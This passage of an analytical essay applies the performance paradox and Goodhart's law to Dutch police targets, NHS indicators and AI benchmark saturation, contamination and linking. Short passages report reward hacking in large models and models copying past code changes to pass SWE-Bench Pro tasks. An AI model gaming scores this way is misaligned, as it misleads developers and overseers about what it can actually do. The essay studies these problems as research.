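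Pressure doesn't always lead to widespread gaming, though. The same article reports that auditors spot-checked 55 NHS trusts and found too few reporting errors to undermine the national trends. In 2003 the Dutch government asked its police forces to send prosecutors 40,000 more suspects a year by 2006, and critics predicted a flood of trivial cases. *Strategisch gedrag bij politie valt mee* (Wiebrens, 2004) found that the number of cases rose by 6.6 percent in the first year while their average seriousness fell by 3.1 percent. Most of that fall came from Rotterdam, where the police had adopted a policy of restoring order in public places. Without Rotterdam, the fall was just over 1 percent, which is within normal yearly variation. About a quarter of the forces could have been gaming the target. One year is a short test, and Wiebrens worked for the prosecution service, but the result counts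 against the idea that a target ruins a measure at once.

### Advice and its costs

Van Thiel and Leeuw repeat Meyer and Gupta's recommendation to use several uncorrelated indicators, to vary them, and to compare results over time and between organizations or units. They add that governments should balance the number of indicators against the pressure they create, because either too much or too little emphasis on measurement can cause a paradox. The Dutch finance ministry advised other ministries to penalize missing information rather than poor results, which would give organizations less reason to hide bad news.

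Using several indicators makes it harder to look good on one by neglecting everything else, but the indicators can conflict. The NHS once judged health authorities by a single efficiency ratio, and some chose whichever operations would raise it. A new government replaced the ratio with several dozen indicators. *Take aim at NHS targets* reports that some of these worked against each other, so an authority that did well on quality of care might do badly on waiting times. Meyer and Gupta would regard that as useful information, but a manager with a fixed budget still has to decide which indicator to fail.

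Changing the indicators makes it harder to compare performance over time. If the Dutch police had switched from clearance rates to cell days in 1999, nobody could have compared 1996 with 2001 on either measure unless someone had kept the old records and recalculated the figures. Wiebrens could make the comparison because the prosecution service already had the data. Frequent changes also leave staff unsure what is expected of them. Smith sees some uncertainty as useful, and suggests that controllers leave it unclear which indicator they will use, so that managers gain less from gaming any one of them. Staff at Global Financial Services might not see uncertainty as useful, because they could no longer tell how their pay was set.

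Comparing units requires common definitions and something to compare them with. In 1999 the Dutch government and the police agreed to introduce performance-based funding by 2001, but in late 2002 the forces still had no uniform way of recording their work. Many public bodies are monopolies, so they have no counterpart.

### How much pressure a measure can take

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pressure can break the link between a measure and a goal, and these only partly match the four processes behind the performance paradox. In the regressional variant, choosing high scorers also means choosing lucky ones. In the extremal variant, scores reach a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, and in the adversarial variant, people with other goals break it. Perverse learning is adversarial,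 and Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in the same category. Selection resembles the regressional variant because luck explains more of the differences among those who remain. Positive learning loosely matches one kind of causal effect, in which training everyone to the same high level leaves mostly random differences. Suppression matches one of the variants only if the organization alters the scores themselves, and the extremal variant has no clear counterpart among the four processes.

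Recent mathematical work makes the comparison with selection more exact. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write a measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They then ask what happens to G when someone accepts only cases with a very high M. If G and ξ follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ, the correlation between measure and goal falls toward zero among the accepted cases, yet their average G keeps rising. They call this "benign" Goodhart.

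For example, suppose a test correlates at .9 with ability among all applicants. The correlation is about .65 among the top tenth of scorers and about .54 among the top hundredth. But the top hundredth are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability. An employer who hires only from this group gets excellent people, but the test is much worse at ranking them than at ranking all applicants, which is very close to running down by selection.

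The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme performance. A very high score then probably reflects a very large error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to occur when the goal, G, is low, so stricter selection drives G toward its minimum. They call this "strong" Goodhart. Fraud could plausibly have the same effect in an organization if invented results can raise a score without limit and honest work cannot.

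AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model to maximize a score that stands for what they want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality early in training. Stronger optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that the scoring system has rarely processed, and superficial features start to dominate the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude score can lead to better results than the status quo if the system pursuing it is limited enough. But a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless the developers specify the score in astronomical detail.

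At least in these models, some amount of pressure is safe, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the score and the goal. A police ministry has no such description, so it would have to adjust the pressure by trial and error and check the results against something other than the indicator. Van Thiel and Leeuw suggest an ombudsman or panels of clients. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test.

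## AI benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

AI developers compare their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. A benchmark might contain 500 software bugs or several thousand exam questions, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Within a few years of a benchmark's release, and sometimes within months, the best models often score almost the same, which researchers call saturation. The benchmark is then little help to a company choosing between those models.

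### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling can be below 100 percent if some of the answer keys are wrong. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation. For example, five models that all score about 20 percent on a mathematics test have stagnated, but a new kind of model could still pull ahead. Matching human performance is not part of the definition of saturation, because models that beat people can still differ from one another.

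To measure saturation, they use the index

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 when all five models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". The standard error is

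SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Normally m would be the number of test items, but here it is the square root of that number, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't get tiny standard errors and very low saturation scores.

The choice of m greatly affects the index. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth 93 percent on 10,000 items. With m at 100, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, R is 0.60 and the index is about 0.70, which is "high" saturation. With m at 10,000, as in the ordinary calculation, the standard error is 0.34 points, R is 6.0 and the index is almost 0, so the best model is clearly better than the fifth. Some discount for large tests is reasonable because many of their items may be near-duplicates, but cutting 10,000 items to 100 is severe.

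Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their settings. When they used the full item count, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (its correlation with the original ranking was 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3 percent stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any count of "saturated" benchmarks.

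The index also covers only the first of the two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. A test that five models fail equally badly would also get a high index, so some benchmarks with high values may only have stagnated.

### What the 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analyzed many properties together.

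The other was the size of the test. Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because the formula for the standard error includes the number of items. Scores of 95 and 93 percent give an index of 0.92 on a test of 500 items and 0.70 on one of 10,000.

Benchmarks with private test items did not visibly last longer than public ones, even though developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out even a large benefit. Answer format made no meaningful difference either, and that comparison is more informative because it covered 28 multiple-choice or similar tests and 31 with open-ended answers. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

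### The four processes, by analogy

Meyer and Gupta wrote about people and organizations, so applying their four processes to AI models is an analogy. Positive learning corresponds to real gains in capability. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems. The answers to those problems could not have leaked because nobody knew them, so much of the gain is probably real.

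A single model near the maximum score does not saturate a benchmark, though. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Vellum, which sells AI development tools, lists 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test will separate Astra from its rivals until they catch up, but it has almost no room left to show whether Astra's successor is better.

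On AI benchmarks, selection happens when weak models drop off leaderboards or analysts look only at the top few. If ability follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and fifth-best models is about 1.4 standard deviations among ten models, but only about 0.8 among a hundred. A benchmark can therefore look more saturated on an index based on the top five models just because the number of models has grown.

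Perverse learning corresponds both to tuning a model to the test and to contamination, where the model's training data included test items or their solutions. The loosest match is between suppression and developers' choice of which scores to publish.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. It succeeds if the repaired code passes tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

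By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the slowdown was due to the models or the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

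That is about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score achieved. Models seemed to have few problems left that they could legitimately solve.

However, some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. On one, its written reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns per problem. Models from all three companies could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. This proves that the models had seen some of this material in training, but not how many points each gained from it. OpenAI also found evidence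 that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. The conclusion is more credible because it also counted against OpenAI's own models. Developers may have trained on the benchmark by accident, unlike teachers who drill pupils for a test, since the problems and fixes were in public code that many companies use for training. This still distorts the ranking, as it does when only some schools drill, because a model can move up by having seen more of the test.

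OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones. Some tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past code changes.

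### Which scores developers still publish

By the autumn of 2026, developers had stopped reporting scores on many older benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) surveyed four leading models in August. None of the four developers reported scores on MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 (mathematics), or HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks).

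Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 also leaves out MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, along with two harder tests, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the tests it includes still separate the models. On GraphWalks, a test of working with very long texts, scores run from 65.0 to 96.2 percent. On SWE-sweep, a coding test, the best score is only 9.6 percent.

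OpenAI was slower to drop old tests. Its September table for Astra still included GPQA Diamond, on which the model scored 96.0 percent, according to Vellum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still reports ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI says Astra scored 100 percent.

Dropping a saturated test hides little, because the top models hardly differ on it. Leaving out a test on which the developer's model did badly would be closer to suppression. Outsiders usually can't tell why a score is missing, and Agarwal and Jain warn that developers may omit one because of cost or marketing. For example, Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 5 on several coding benchmarks, although the model had the highest score in the survey on SWE-Bench Pro.

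### Benchmarks that rise and fall together

Meyer and Gupta's argument depends on weak correlations between measures of firms. The analogy with AI fails here, because AI benchmarks tend to correlate strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its own data, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

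Krakauer then looked for the weighted combination of scores that accounted for the most variation, the method psychologists use to study general intelligence. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, this combination accounted for 90 percent of the variation. In tests of people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent.

Part of this correlation is due to models improving over time. Early models are bad at almost everything and later ones are good at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the mean correlation fell to 0.71 and the share of variation to 77 percent, both still high.

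The "fall" in the title is the lower share among newer models. On four benchmarks, the share was 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent for those released in the next six months, and 64 percent for later ones. Krakauer suggests that models are specializing, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. But the last group contains only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Saturation could also lower the share without any specialization, because noise reduces correlations more when real differences between models are small.

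Some separate evidence suggests that models specialize. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted each model's scores from its overall ability. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse. They consider this weak evidence, and the SWE-bench results may partly reflect training exposure.

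A firm that moves from return on investment to customer satisfaction is measuring something different, but AI developers often replace a benchmark with a harder one of the same kind, such as MMLU with MMLU-Pro. The new test is useful because scores on it are still spread out, even if it is correlated with the old one and would rank a wide range of models in much the same order.

### When a saturated benchmark means a solved task

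Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid and the best models converge near its ceiling, the models may have mastered the task, which is an example of what Meyer and Gupta call positive learning. A company that needs software to read invoices may be glad that five models all do it almost perfectly, since it can then choose the cheapest.

How close to perfect a model has to be depends on the use. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts autopilots, for which the last fraction of a percent may be what counts, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could be transformative. A model that scores 99 percent makes ten times as many errors as one that scores 99.9 percent. That difference may not matter if each error is a slightly wrong invoice, but it would matter a great deal to an airline.

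A high score is also weak evidence of mastery if the test is narrow or its solutions have leaked. Faulty tests helped limit how high models could score on SWE-bench Verified, so scores leveling off near that limit did not show that models had mastered software engineering.

### Comparing the remedies

The usual response to saturation is a harder test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models why this works and why it gets expensive. An item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because they all get easier items right and much harder items wrong. As models improve, the useful items become harder, and fewer experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of replacing tests therefore rises faster and faster, but they assume this acceleration in their model and do not prove it.

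New tests can also stop being useful quickly, as SWE-Bench Pro did. Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of items that test-makers keep replacing, with public procedures and independent oversight. This should reduce contamination, although the result for private tests is a reason not to expect too much from secrecy alone. Changing the items also makes it harder to compare results over time, as changing police indicators does. Artificial Analysis uses revised and harder versions of tests, and its current set includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a "hard subset" of another benchmark, CritPt v2.

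Test-makers can instead add more items of the same difficulty. Larger tests can detect smaller differences between models, as extra at-bats do for hitters, but the number of items needed rises rapidly as the gap shrinks. In the ordinary calculation, a gap between 95 and 93 percent becomes statistically significant at about 1,080 items, while a gap between 95 and 94.5 percent needs about 15,300. Extra items don't help if they are faulty or if models have already seen them.

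Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test-makers decide in advance when they will revise or withdraw a benchmark, for instance when the top models become statistically indistinguishable. That would have been more orderly than OpenAI's two reversals within a year. But a test that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones. Agarwal and Jain found that Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, but the leading developers had stopped publishing scores on those tests, so nobody could use them to compare the two groups' current models. It may be better to keep running old benchmarks but stop using them to rank the best models.

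A fourth approach links many benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test shows how A and B compare, and the scores then show how much harder the third test is than the first. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this for dozens of benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

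expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

The formula also shows how a benchmark stops separating models. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 for the ARC-AGI benchmark. A model with a capability of 145 should score 48 percent, and one at 150 should score 72 percent. Models at 160 and 165 are just as far apart in capability, but their expected scores are 96 and 98 percent. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent of the possible range.

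Linking lets analysts compare models released years apart, even if they never took the same test. It doesn't add information missing from the original tests, so if every benchmark in the index were saturated, the best models would be as hard to separate on the combined scale as on any single test. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models have yet done well. The method also treats capability as a single number, which hides any specialization.

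Reducing AI benchmarks to a single scale works only because their scores correlate so strongly. The same method would make little sense for the companies Meyer and Gupta studied. Their performance measures correlate weakly, so a single scale would discard most of the information.
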